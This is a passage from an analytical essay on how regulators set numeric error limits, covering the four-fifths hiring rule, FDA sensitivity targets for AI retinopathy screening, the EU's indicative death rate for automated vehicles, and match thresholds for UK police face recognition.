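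The Justice Department went further in June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines are unconstitutional, because holding employers responsible for unequal results regardless of intent pushes them to make decisions based on race. The opinion's main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better. Minority candidates had passed at about half the white rate, well below four-fifths. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the successful candidates, because it lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The Office of Legal Counsel also objects to the burden of validating tests. It counts 19 to 34 "essential" documentation requirements, depending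 on the type of study. In its view, courts should presume that tests are related to the job and use disparate impact only to uncover probable intentional discrimination.

The New Haven case shows that employers can overreact to a low ratio. The Office of Legal Counsel also complains that virtually every employment practice affects some group adversely, but the 80% threshold partly answers this by letting employers ignore most small gaps. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the law as one of the few existing checks on automated hiring. She argues that the law applies the right test to any screening tool, which is whether it measures what the job requires.

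Agencies soon acted on the opinion. The federal personnel office, OPM, removed the Guidelines from its hiring regulations effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. HR Daily Advisor reported that the Labor Department repealed the contractor regulations that contained them, effective 26 October. The EEOC's proposed repeal went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the final rule was planned for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

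None of these decisions was based on evidence that 80% was too high or too low, and changing the threshold to 70% or 90% would not have resolved the Justice Department's objection. Repealing the Guidelines leaves the Civil Rights Act in place, including the disparate-impact provisions that Congress added in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue private employers under the Act. Courts in those cases never treated the four-fifths rule as binding.

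## Eye-disease screening: 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity

The four-fifths rule compares groups but doesn't measure whether the employer chose the right people. Regulators of medical tests can limit errors directly, because a slower and better examination can usually establish who has the disease. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. It tests for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. Its developer, IDx, reported that the system had exceeded targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, but the 85% was an assumption used to plan the trial. To succeed, IDx-DR had to show a sensitivity above 75%.

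### The trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial in which ten American primary care practices enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training and took two pictures of each retina. The AI system, IDx-DR, then reported that the patient had "more than mild" retinopathy, that they did not, or that the pictures were too poor to tell. Afterwards, professional photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures and a scan of the retina's thickness. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the AI's answers, and their grades counted as the truth.

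Both methods produced a usable result for 819 people. IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 who had the disease (87.4%) and gave a negative result for 556 of the 621 who did not (89.5%). The main published figures, 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, come from a statistical model. The model corrects the specificity figure because the practices sought out people with high blood sugar partway through the study to find enough cases.

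### What IDx-DR had to beat

The researchers tried to rule out two claims, called null hypotheses: that the sensitivity was below 75% and that the specificity was below 77.5%. The trial would succeed only if it ruled out both, with at most a 2.5% risk of error on each. This meant that the lower confidence bound for each measure, roughly the lowest true value that still fits the data, had to be above the figure in its null hypothesis. The system detected 173 of 198 cases, which gave a lower bound of 81.1% for sensitivity, above the required 75%.

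The figures of 85% and 82.5% were the alternative hypotheses, the performance that the planners assumed when they worked out how many patients they needed. If the true sensitivity is 85%, the number of ill patients that gives the trial an 85% chance of ruling out 75% is

[(1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 1.04 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.85 − 0.75)]² ≈ 149

The 1.96 corresponds to the 2.5% risk of error and the 1.04 to the 85% chance of success, which equals the assumed sensitivity only by coincidence. Abràmoff and colleagues give the same number, 149. Ruling out 80% instead would have taken about 530 ill patients, and so about 2,200 participants. They write that the alternatives reflected "anticipated enrollment numbers, and pre-specified regulatory requirements", so the number of people the company expected to enroll probably helped to set the standard.

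The trial did not show that IDx-DR's sensitivity was above 85%. A system with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would detect at least 173 of 198 patients in about one trial in five. IDx-DR would have needed about 179 detections to raise the lower confidence bound above 85%. The specificity result was stronger, since its lower bound of 86.5% was above both 77.5% and 82.5%.

Yet Abràmoff and colleagues list 85% and 82.5% as "superiority endpoints" and write that the system exceeded both. They return to the null hypotheses in a worst-case analysis covering 40 people whom the reading centre could not fully grade. If the AI had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with a lower bound of 76.7%. They correctly note that this would still have ruled out the "inferiority hypotheses", but 80.7% is below the 85% they call an endpoint.

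In its summary of the device, the FDA called 85.0% and 82.5% "performance thresholds" and left out 75% and 77.5%, according to the copy in Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018), part of a company's online collection of FDA records. Anyone who read only that summary would reasonably conclude that 85% was the pass mark.

### Where the figures came from

The obvious comparison is with an eye doctor. To put their results in context, Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% by the same grading standard. They don't derive their targets from these studies, though even the 75% floor is slightly above the highest of the three sensitivities.

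The comparison also leaves out specificity, where doctors do better. Lim and colleagues later compared ophthalmologists with EyeArt, a rival AI system. *Artificial intelligence-driven transformations in diabetes care* reports that EyeArt's sensitivity was 96%, compared with 27% for the doctors, but its specificity was 88%, compared with 99% for the doctors.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues give a different explanation in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024), published six years after the authorisation. They write that the FDA's thresholds were 80% for both sensitivity and specificity, and that the agency led a Delphi process, in which experts typically answer questions in rounds and revise their answers after seeing those of the others. The researchers then subtracted margins of 5 points for sensitivity and 2.5 for specificity, which gives the null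 figures of 75% and 77.5%. Adding the same margins to 80% gives 85% and 82.5%, so the planners may have placed both pairs symmetrically around the experts' figure. That is an inference from the arithmetic, and the 2018 paper mentions neither the 80% nor the Delphi process. Abràmoff was a director and shareholder of the company in 2018, so the 2024 account is not independent.

If that account is right, the 85% figure began as an agreement among experts. The FDA gave reasons for tolerating some errors. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch a case that an earlier one missed, and a false alarm only sends someone to an eye examination that they should have every year anyway. IDx-DR also detected disease in 37 of the 38 people whose sight was threatened, so most of the cases it missed were less urgent. These are good reasons to accept a sensitivity below 100%, but they don't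 justify choosing 85% over 80% or 90%.

### Later trials used other figures

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it created a new category, "retinal diagnostic software device", with special controls that every product in the category must meet. Companies must measure sensitivity and specificity under realistic conditions, report confidence intervals, train users and describe the test's performance on the label. The controls do not include the 85% and 82.5% figures or set any other minimum for sensitivity or specificity. A later product can reach the market if the FDA finds it "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which leaves room for judgement about how accurate it must be.

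The table shows the figures companies set for their trials and the results, with lower confidence bounds in brackets. AEYE-DS is a third company's system, and LumineticsGo is a version of IDx-DR for a cheaper handheld camera.

| System | Target: sensitivity / specificity | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 75% / 77.5% | 87.4% (81.1%) | 89.5% (86.5%) |
| EyeArt | 90% / 82.5% | 95.5% (92.4%) | 85.0% (82.6%) |
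| AEYE-DS, one picture per eye | 82% / 87% | 93.0% (83.3%) | 91.4% (88.2%) |
| AEYE-DS, two pictures per eye | 82% / 87% | 94.7% (85.6%) | 88.6% (85.2%) |
| LumineticsGo | 75% / 77.5% | 79.6% (75.1%) | 88.4% (86.1%) |

EyeArt comes closest to supporting the idea that the IDx-DR figures became a standard, but its developer, Eyenuk, began its trial in April 2017, a year before the FDA authorised IDx-DR, so it can't have treated that decision as a precedent. Physics World's *Commercial AI system enables autonomous detection of vision threatening diabetic retinopathy* gives the trial's endpoints as a sensitivity above 90% and a specificity above 82.5%. In *Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Autonomous Detection* (2021), Ipp and colleagues report results that cleared both, though the lower bound for specificity did so by only a tenth of a point. Eyewire's *Eyenuk announces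 publication of strong EyeArt pivotal clinical trial results* reports that the FDA advised on the design, as it had for IDx-DR, so the shared 82.5% may have come from the agency.

The FDA doesn't seem to have applied 82.5% as a strict floor either. Innolitics' *EyeArt* (2020) reproduces a summary that divides 655 of the participants into four groups. The lower bound for specificity was below 82.5% in three of them, including one at 78.1%, and the FDA cleared EyeArt on this analysis. These results don't mean that EyeArt performed badly, because small groups have wide margins of error.

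AEYE-DS had different goals again, including a lower bound of 82% for sensitivity. According to Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* (2022), the system detected 53 of 57 people with the disease. One more miss would have dropped the lower bound to about 81%, and the system would have failed that goal. The version with two pictures per eye missed its specificity goal, but the FDA cleared it anyway. The company argued that some extra referrals were acceptable because the test was even more sensitive with two pictures. In 2024 the FDA also cleared AEYE-DS for a handheld camera. The FDA's summary (2024) gives sensitivities of 92% and 93% in two studies, with lower bounds of 79% and 80%, both below the company's earlier goal of 82%.

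The LumineticsGo trial is the clearest evidence that 85% did not harden into a standard. The developer, by then called Digital Diagnostics, kept the null-hypothesis figures of 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity. It reported success with a sensitivity of 79.6%, which is below the old "endpoint" of 85% and slightly below the 80% that Abràmoff and colleagues attribute to the FDA. If any figures hardened, they were the null figures, which the FDA's summary of IDx-DR had left out, though only within one company. The main LumineticsGo analysis measured sensitivity per eye, whereas the IDx-DR trial measured it per person. Per person, LumineticsGo's sensitivity was 81.5%.

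Abràmoff and colleagues defend the lower sensitivity on the grounds that a cheaper camera could reach more people. The share of all cases that a screening system finds is roughly its sensitivity, times the share of tests that give a result, times the share of people who get tested. The product of the first two factors is 0.872 × 0.961 = 0.838 for the original system and 0.815 × 0.958 = 0.781 for the handheld one. The handheld system therefore finds more cases overall if it reaches at least 7% more people. This is a strong argument for a health service, since many Americans with diabetes skip the recommended examinations, but a patient whose clinic would otherwise have bought the better camera faces a higher chance that disease is missed.

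The same trial shows that a sensitivity figure means little without its reference standard. When the Wisconsin experts graded only the handheld camera's pictures, LumineticsGo agreed with them on 97.3% of diseased eyes. Its sensitivity was 79.6% when measured against the wider pictures and the retinal scans, and by that standard the experts' own sensitivity from the handheld pictures was only 67.2%. A company could therefore meet an 85% requirement by choosing the easier standard, without improving its product.

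### Results from clinics and screening programmes

Clinics that use such a system soon learn about its false alarms, because a specialist examines the people it refers. Missed cases are harder to notice, because these patients go home with a negative result. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used IDx-DR, but counting its misses would require re-examining patients it had cleared.

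Researchers have instead run AI systems on pictures that clinics had already taken and graded. In *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues (2019), several of whom worked for Eyenuk, used an earlier version of EyeArt on pictures from 101,710 visits to 404 primary care clinics. The review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* reports that it had 91.3% sensitivity and 91.1% specificity. A smaller study of 498 patients in the Canary Islands, *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy*, found 100% sensitivity and 93.5% specificity for EyeArt, but it used ophthalmologists' ordinary assessments as the standard.

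Some systems have done worse in independent comparisons. A 2026 review in Retinal Physician describes a test of seven systems on pictures from 23,724 American veterans, in which sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. The researchers did not name the systems, so a clinic can't tell whether it has one of the less sensitive ones. In England, another team tested eight named systems on about 200,000 screening visits. Sensitivity for disease that needed referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, while the English programme requires its human graders to exceed 85%. False alarms varied much more, from 4.3% to 61.4% of people with no visible retinopathy.

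The FDA's later clearances show no sign that these results led it to set a minimum or change the figures it had discussed with companies. A system called iPredict-DR, which the FDA (2026) cleared in July, was still compared with IDx-DR, and its manufacturer described its sensitivity and specificity as "clinically acceptable". The review in Retinal Physician recommends that health services test each system on their own patients before they use it, but doesn't call for a new threshold.

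## Driverless cars: one death in ten million hours

Researchers can measure the error rate of an eye test with a few hundred patients, because specialists can examine the same eyes. Measuring how often a new driverless car will kill people takes far longer, because even ordinary traffic causes only about one death in several million hours of driving. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, nevertheless suggests in a footnote that manufacturers could consider a limit of 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation, or one in ten million hours.

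The footnote belongs to a paragraph that lets each manufacturer define its own acceptance criteria. Where the data exist, the manufacturer must take into account accident records, the performance of "competently and carefully driven" vehicles and the state of the art. The footnote describes 10^-7 as "indicative" and based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars, but gives no calculation. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk.

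The regulation's binding requirement is that a fully automated vehicle must not increase the overall risk to its occupants and other road users compared with manually driven vehicles. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), an official addendum on testing, quotes a further condition that the risk must not increase in any scenario relevant to safety. A robotaxi that protected its passengers better than an ordinary taxi but hit more cyclists at junctions would therefore fail, even if its overall risk were lower.

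### The figure began as one error in a billion hours

A July 2021 draft, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation* (2021), instead set an "indicative target" of at most 10^-9 hazardous errors per hour. Aviation uses this figure for catastrophic failures, but the draft attributed it to the "minimum endogenous mortality risk".

That principle comes from railway engineering. In rich countries, children between about 5 and 15 have the lowest death rate of any age group, conventionally put at 2 in 10,000 a year. Under the principle, a new technical system should add no more than about a twentieth of that rate, or 1 in 100,000 a year, to anyone's risk of death. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives roughly 1.1 × 10^-9 per hour. The draft doesn't show these steps, but they probably explain its figure. If so, the figure's meaning changed, because the railway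 principle counts deaths per person for every hour of life, including sleep, while the draft counted errors per hour that a vehicle operates.

The draft still has comments in its margins. CITA, an association of vehicle inspection bodies, pointed out that the draft also defined unreasonable risk as more risk than a competently and carefully driven car poses, and wrote that this contradicted the 10^-9. A drafter replied by asking whether one might be an internal target for the manufacturer and the other a target for market introduction. CLEPA, which represents parts suppliers, found it "unclear how to link" 10^-9 to the driving scenarios in which authorities would test the cars, and the reply was "Is it necessary to link?"

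CITA was right that the two standards were far apart. People die in ordinary traffic more than a hundred times as often as the draft would have allowed hazardous errors of any kind, including those that hurt nobody.

The technology industry wanted the target removed for other reasons. DIGITALEUROPE's *comments on the second draft Implementing Act on the Automated Driving System* (2021) proposed that the provisions on error targets focus on how manufacturers demonstrate safety. Its suggested wording is almost identical to the draft's general sentence on the subject, without the number.

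By August 2022 the Commission had changed the figure from 10^-9 for errors to 10^-7 for deaths, based it on accident data instead of natural mortality, and moved it to a footnote. It had also weakened the definition of unreasonable risk. The 2021 draft used a competently and carefully driven vehicle as the comparison, but the final definition uses only "a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations. Manufacturers must still take careful driving into account when data are available.

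The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a group that campaigns for safer roads, had objected to the paragraph itself a few months earlier, in its *Response to the draft implementing act on certain automated driving systems (ADS)* (2022). ETSC argued that regulators should set acceptable safety levels and manufacturers should show they meet them. It also wanted the criteria to count serious injuries as well as deaths, to require more safety than human drivers currently achieve, and to become stricter over time. The Commission left the paragraph unchanged.

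### An example that stayed an example

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, describes the footnote as "merely one example" of how to use accident data. A company may choose deaths per kilometre or per trip, injuries, collisions or even a qualitative criterion. Where good data are missing, it may propose assumptions based on expert judgement.

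The guidance acknowledges that the figure has weaknesses. An average over the transport system doesn't describe any particular service, so a robotaxi company should use figures for taxis and an automated freight company should use figures for lorries. Accident statistics also mix careful drivers with drunk and reckless ones, and Ciuffo and colleagues warn that fatal accidents are especially unrepresentative of careful drivers. They suggest that manufacturers could compensate by setting a more ambitious threshold, though this is not required.

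In March 2026 *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules but did not change the annex that contains the footnote. Its main purpose was to prepare for unlimited sales of cars that park themselves. Other driverless vehicles are still limited to 1,500 registrations per type a year. The approval authority now sets the pass and fail criteria for the parking systems, which is closer to what ETSC wanted.

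So 10^-7 has not formally become a fixed standard, unlike the one-in-a-million cancer risk. An approval authority could still treat it as a requirement in practice. Outsiders might not find out, because manufacturers show their detailed safety analysis only to inspectors.

### What the limit would allow on the road

Converting a limit per hour into a limit per kilometre requires an average speed. At an average of v kilometres per hour, 10^-7 deaths per hour equals 100/v deaths per billion kilometres. The table applies this conversion to the four services in the guidance, using illustrative speeds.

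| Automated service | Human-driven comparison | Assumed average speed | Deaths allowed per billion km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valet parking | Parking | 10 km/h | 10 |
| Shuttle | Buses | 15 km/h | 6.7 |
| Robotaxi | Taxis | 25 km/h | 4 |
| Freight between hubs | Lorries | 80 km/h | 1.25 |

The shuttle could kill five times as many people per kilometre as the lorry and still meet the same hourly limit. A company could also meet the limit by slowing its vehicles down, if the longer journeys did not cause more deaths. Passengers want to get somewhere, so measuring deaths per kilometre or per trip would usually be more sensible.

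The Council of the EU gives 20,400 deaths on EU roads for 2023. The EU has roughly 290 million cars, vans, lorries and buses, and if they average 12,000 kilometres a year, they cover about 3.5 trillion kilometres. That makes about 6 deaths per billion kilometres. At an average of 40 km/h, this is 2.3 deaths per ten million hours, compared with the one that the footnote allows.

This estimate is rough, because the average speed is a guess and some of the dead were motorcyclists or cyclists who crashed alone. But it suggests that the footnote's limit is somewhat stricter than the present average, and that 10^-7 is just the power of ten nearest to that average. If all EU traffic averaged 40 km/h and caused one death per ten million hours, about 8,700 people a year would still die.

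### Thirty million hours without a death

The zero-failure bound requires 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car meets the limit. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each running 5,000 hours a year, would need six years. At 40 km/h, the cars would cover 1.2 billion kilometres. If their true death rate were exactly at the limit, the expected number of deaths during the test would be three. Even a car twice as safe as the limit requires would have less than one chance in four of completing the test without a death.

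The best-known early statement of this problem for cars is *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that driverless cars are no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, because the margin of error on a count of n deaths is about 1.96/√n. At the US rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish how safe the cars are before they go on sale, and that regulators need other methods and rules that can adapt as evidence arrives.

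Under the EU's cap on registrations, that evidence comes late. A company that registered 1,500 cars at the start of each year, and ran each for 5,000 hours a year, would take two years and four months to reach 30 million hours. By then it would have 4,500 cars on the road and would probably have changed their software many times, so the earlier hours would be weaker evidence about the current software.

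Approval authorities therefore spend much of their effort on behaviour that they can check on a track. For example, when another vehicle cuts in, the automated one must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is at least

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the speed at which the vehicles approach each other, β the braking deceleration, ρ the delay before braking starts and τ the time it takes to reach full braking. For a car with seated, belted passengers, the values assumed in the regulation are β = 6 m/s², ρ = 0.1 seconds and τ = 0.3 seconds. When v is 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 seconds. A tester can tell within minutes whether a car meets this threshold, but nobody can test a death rate that quickly.

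CLEPA's question remains, though, because passing a track test does not show how often dangerous situations arise on the road. The Joint Research Centre's guidance offers some ways to connect the two. A company can simulate many scenarios and weight each by its frequency in real traffic, or replay recordings of whole journeys with the current software. Simulation covers far more situations than driving does, but its results are only as accurate as the estimated frequencies and the model of what the sensors miss.

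Another suggestion is to split a failure into parts and test them separately, for instance by measuring how often a camera and a radar each miss a pedestrian. As with aircraft systems, multiplying the two rates gives the rate at which both miss only if the misses are independent. They may not be, because heavy rain or an unusual posture could make a pedestrian hard for both sensors to recognise.

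### Rules that describe a driver

The United Nations has chosen not to set such a number. On 24 June 2026, its forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. The regulation, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. According to a United Nations notice (2026), it will count as adopted unless countries block it within six months.

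Under Regulation 185, manufacturers must provide a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They must also have an audited system for managing safety and must monitor their vehicles after sale. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to March 2026 minutes on the website GlobalAutoRegs. Automated driving must match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver, UN News (2026) reports. A parallel text for countries outside the UN's approval system says "competent and careful", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

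Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles, but the Act itself sets no tolerable failure rate.

Comparing driverless cars with careful drivers gives a stricter limit than comparing them with average ones. Suppose that drunk, tired and reckless people do a fifth of all driving and cause half of the deaths. Everyone else then causes the other half in four fifths of the driving, so their death rate is about 63% of the average. A limit of 10^-7 deaths per hour based on the average would fall to about 6 × 10^-8, and the test would grow from 30 million hours to 48 million. These shares are invented, and the real ones depend on who counts as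 careful. Accident records rarely show how carefully people drove on the millions of trips that ended safely.

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk (2025)* finds a "minor weak spot" here in the EU regulation and an older UN one on automated lane keeping. Both take human driving as the baseline but leave unclear how manufacturers should deal with anything beyond net accident statistics. The weak spot seems more than minor, because two companies that choose different careful drivers can reach opposite conclusions about the same car. The rules still have an advantage over the footnote, because an authority can reject a car for driving badly before it kills anyone.

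### How much safer people want the cars to be

These rules assume that matching a good driver is enough, but surveys suggest that much of the public wants more. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various frequencies of traffic deaths and injuries. One group judged self-driving vehicles and the other judged vehicles with human drivers. Comparing the groups' answers showed that self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be equally acceptable. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about one hundredth of the current one.

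A fivefold improvement on the rough EU estimate of 2.3 deaths per ten million hours would set the limit at about 5 × 10^-8 deaths per hour, half the footnote's figure. The fleet of 1,000 cars would have to run for about 13 years without a death to demonstrate that improvement, and for about 260 years to demonstrate a hundredfold one.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan looked for the reasons behind such demands in three experiments with 4,566 participants, published in 2021 as *How safe is safe enough?* They found that people make these demands because they distrust algorithms more than they distrust humans, and because most think they drive better than average. Someone who believes they are much safer than the average driver has no reason to get into a car that is only slightly safer than average. The researchers found these biases hard to reduce.

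The demands are a poor basis for a limit if they rest on people's mistaken beliefs about their own driving. Kalra and Groves argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that waiting for nearly perfect cars could lead to many avoidable deaths. They modelled what would happen if the US allowed driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, instead of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in most of their scenarios, partly because the cars improved with experience.

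The argument gives every death equal weight. A pedestrian who never agreed to share the road with driverless cars might reasonably object to being put at risk while the cars improve through experience. A few shocking crashes could also reduce the number of lives saved, if they lead a government to ban the cars. The EU guidance takes a middle course and lets manufacturers consider society's low tolerance for crashes by automated vehicles.

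People's survey answers may also differ from what they do. By November 2026 the American company Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week, although nobody had shown that its cars were a hundred times as safe as human drivers. But its passengers chose to ride, so they may not be typical of the people surveyed.

### What 270 million miles can settle

Waymo's cars have now driven about as many miles as Kalra and Paddock's shortest test requires. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers.

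The sample is large enough to compare injury crashes. If comparable human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, they would have had 1,080 over this distance, and Waymo's cars about 194. Chance could easily move Waymo's number by about 27 either way, which would put the reduction between about 80% and 85%. The choice of which human drivers to compare with matters more. But even if truly comparable drivers had only half as many injury crashes as Waymo assumed, its cars would still have had 64% fewer. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in the places where the cars mostly drive, although it comes from the company itself.

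There have been too few deaths to estimate their rate precisely. At least two people had died in crashes involving Waymo cars by the end of 2025, in both cases after another vehicle hit the Waymo. If these were the only deaths by June 2026, the data would fit a true rate anywhere from about a tenth of the US average to nearly double it. At 25 km/h, 270 million miles take about 17 million hours, so even a record with no deaths would have fallen well short of the 30 million death-free hours that the EU's footnote implies. Nobody can yet check whether deaths fall in line with injuries, and they may not, because fatal crashes tend to happen at higher speeds.

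An average failure rate can also hide a weakness in particular situations. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused its driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but continued to carry passengers on city streets. Since nobody was hurt, these incidents would not have counted towards the injury rate or the EU's 10^-7 figure.

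## Police face recognition: a match threshold raised and then lowered

A few hundred participants and a large collection of photographs are enough to measure how often face-recognition software confuses two people, whereas nobody can yet say precisely how often driverless cars kill people. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, has measured the error rates of two face-recognition systems that British police use. The police therefore knew the rates at a range of settings, but had no agreed limit on how high they could be. In 2024 police chiefs raised the match threshold on one system to reduce bias, then reversed the change a month later because forces were getting too few leads.

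Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, compares it with the lists for other pictures, and gives each comparison a similarity score. The police choose a match threshold, the score above which the software reports a possible match. Two pictures of the same person usually score higher than pictures of two different people, but the ranges overlap. Suppose a poor picture of a wanted man scores 0.58 against his police photograph, while a stranger who resembles him scores 0.61. A threshold of 0.60 misses the wanted man and reports the stranger. Raising it to 0.62 removes the false match, and lowering it to 0.57 finds the wanted man but still reports the stranger. The choice of threshold therefore sets both the false positive rate and the false negative rate.

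### Street cameras: 17 false alerts per 100,000 passers-by

Live face recognition systems compare people walking past a camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), describes a test for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police (the Met). In the summer of 2022, 405 participants, mostly film extras and police cadets, joined the crowds at five real deployments and walked past the cameras about 4,000 times in total. Mansfield replayed the video against 178,000 police photographs of other people, divided equally among Asian, Black and White men and women, so any match was a false alert. In a second run he added the participants' own photographs, to see how often the software recognised them.

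The Met's real watchlists had up to about 10,000 photographs. A passer-by is more likely to resemble someone on a longer list, so Mansfield divided the false alert rates by 17.8 to estimate what the Met should expect.

| Threshold | Watchlist members recognised | False alerts, 178,000 photographs | False alerts, 10,000 photographs | Per 100,000 passers-by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% | 65 |
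| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% | 27 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% | 14 |
| 0.60, looser face detection | 89% | 0.30% | 0.017% | 17 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | below 0.004% | fewer than 4 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | below 0.004% | fewer than 4 |

The main published result is the second row for 0.60, which was the software's default threshold. Twelve of the 4,000 walks set off a false alert, so for 100,000 passers-by the expected number is

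12/4,000 ÷ 17.8 × 100,000 ≈ 17

If 20 of those 100,000 people were on the watchlist, the system would recognise about 18 of them. Nearly half of its alerts would be wrong, even though only about one passer-by in 6,000 sets off a false alert.

At 0.56, the software falsely matched 33 participants, of whom 22 were Black, eight Asian and three White, although White people made 45% of the walks. Mansfield found this difference statistically significant and recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above where possible. At 0.60, with the looser detection, the false alerts involved four Asian participants, three Black and none White, a difference he did not find significant. But seven people are too few to rule out a difference. If the software had picked seven participants at random, the chance of picking no White ones would have been about 2%, though a comparison chosen after seeing the results doesn't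 prove bias. The software also recognised Black women on 83% of their walks and everybody else on 90%. The p-value for that gap was 0.051, just above the conventional cut-off of 0.05.

The Met treated the study as evidence that its system was unbiased. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Met's live face recognition, told The Guardian in 2025 that the study did not support the force's claims.

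The Met raised its match threshold from a minimum of 0.60 to 0.64 in July 2024, according to its annual report, quoted in Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. South Wales Police has also adopted 0.64. The forces may have chosen this setting because it was the lowest at which the test produced no false alerts. With the same face detection, the higher threshold misses about six more of every 100 wanted people who walk past.

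The lack of false alerts at a threshold of 0.64 is weaker evidence than it looks. The table's limit of about 4 false alerts per 100,000 passers-by comes from applying the zero-failure bound to 4,000 walks. But each participant walked past about ten times, and a face that resembles somebody on the list will tend to do so every time. Counting the 405 participants instead of the walks raises the limit to about 42 per 100,000.

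The record on the street is much better. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports ten false alerts from more than three million faces, or 0.0003%. That is about one per 300,000, so the risk to any one passer-by was tiny. Eight of the ten alerts involved Black people. The Met called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether the imbalance is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If a quarter were, the chance of at least eight of the ten being Black would be about 1 in 2,400, and if half were, about 1 in 18.

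One false alert can still be unpleasant. In February 2024 the software matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) records that officers doubted he was the man they wanted, but questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. He and the campaigner Silkie Carlo challenged the Met's policy in the High Court, which dismissed the claim in April 2026. They had argued that the policy gave officers too much discretion, not that it was disproportionate, so the judges had no reason to consider how many false alerts are too many.

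### A guideline of 1 in 1,000

The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics*, part of the national guidance on live face recognition, comes closest to setting a British limit. Based on "operational experience to date", it suggests that "in most scenarios" false alerts should involve no more than 0.1% of the people who pass the camera.

The College doesn't say which experience it means, but Mansfield gives about 0.1% as the average false alert rate of earlier versions of the NEC software in four deployments. The College therefore probably based its guideline on what an old system could achieve, without separately judging what the public should tolerate. The guideline would allow 100 false alerts per 100,000 passers-by, about 300 times the rate the Met now reports.

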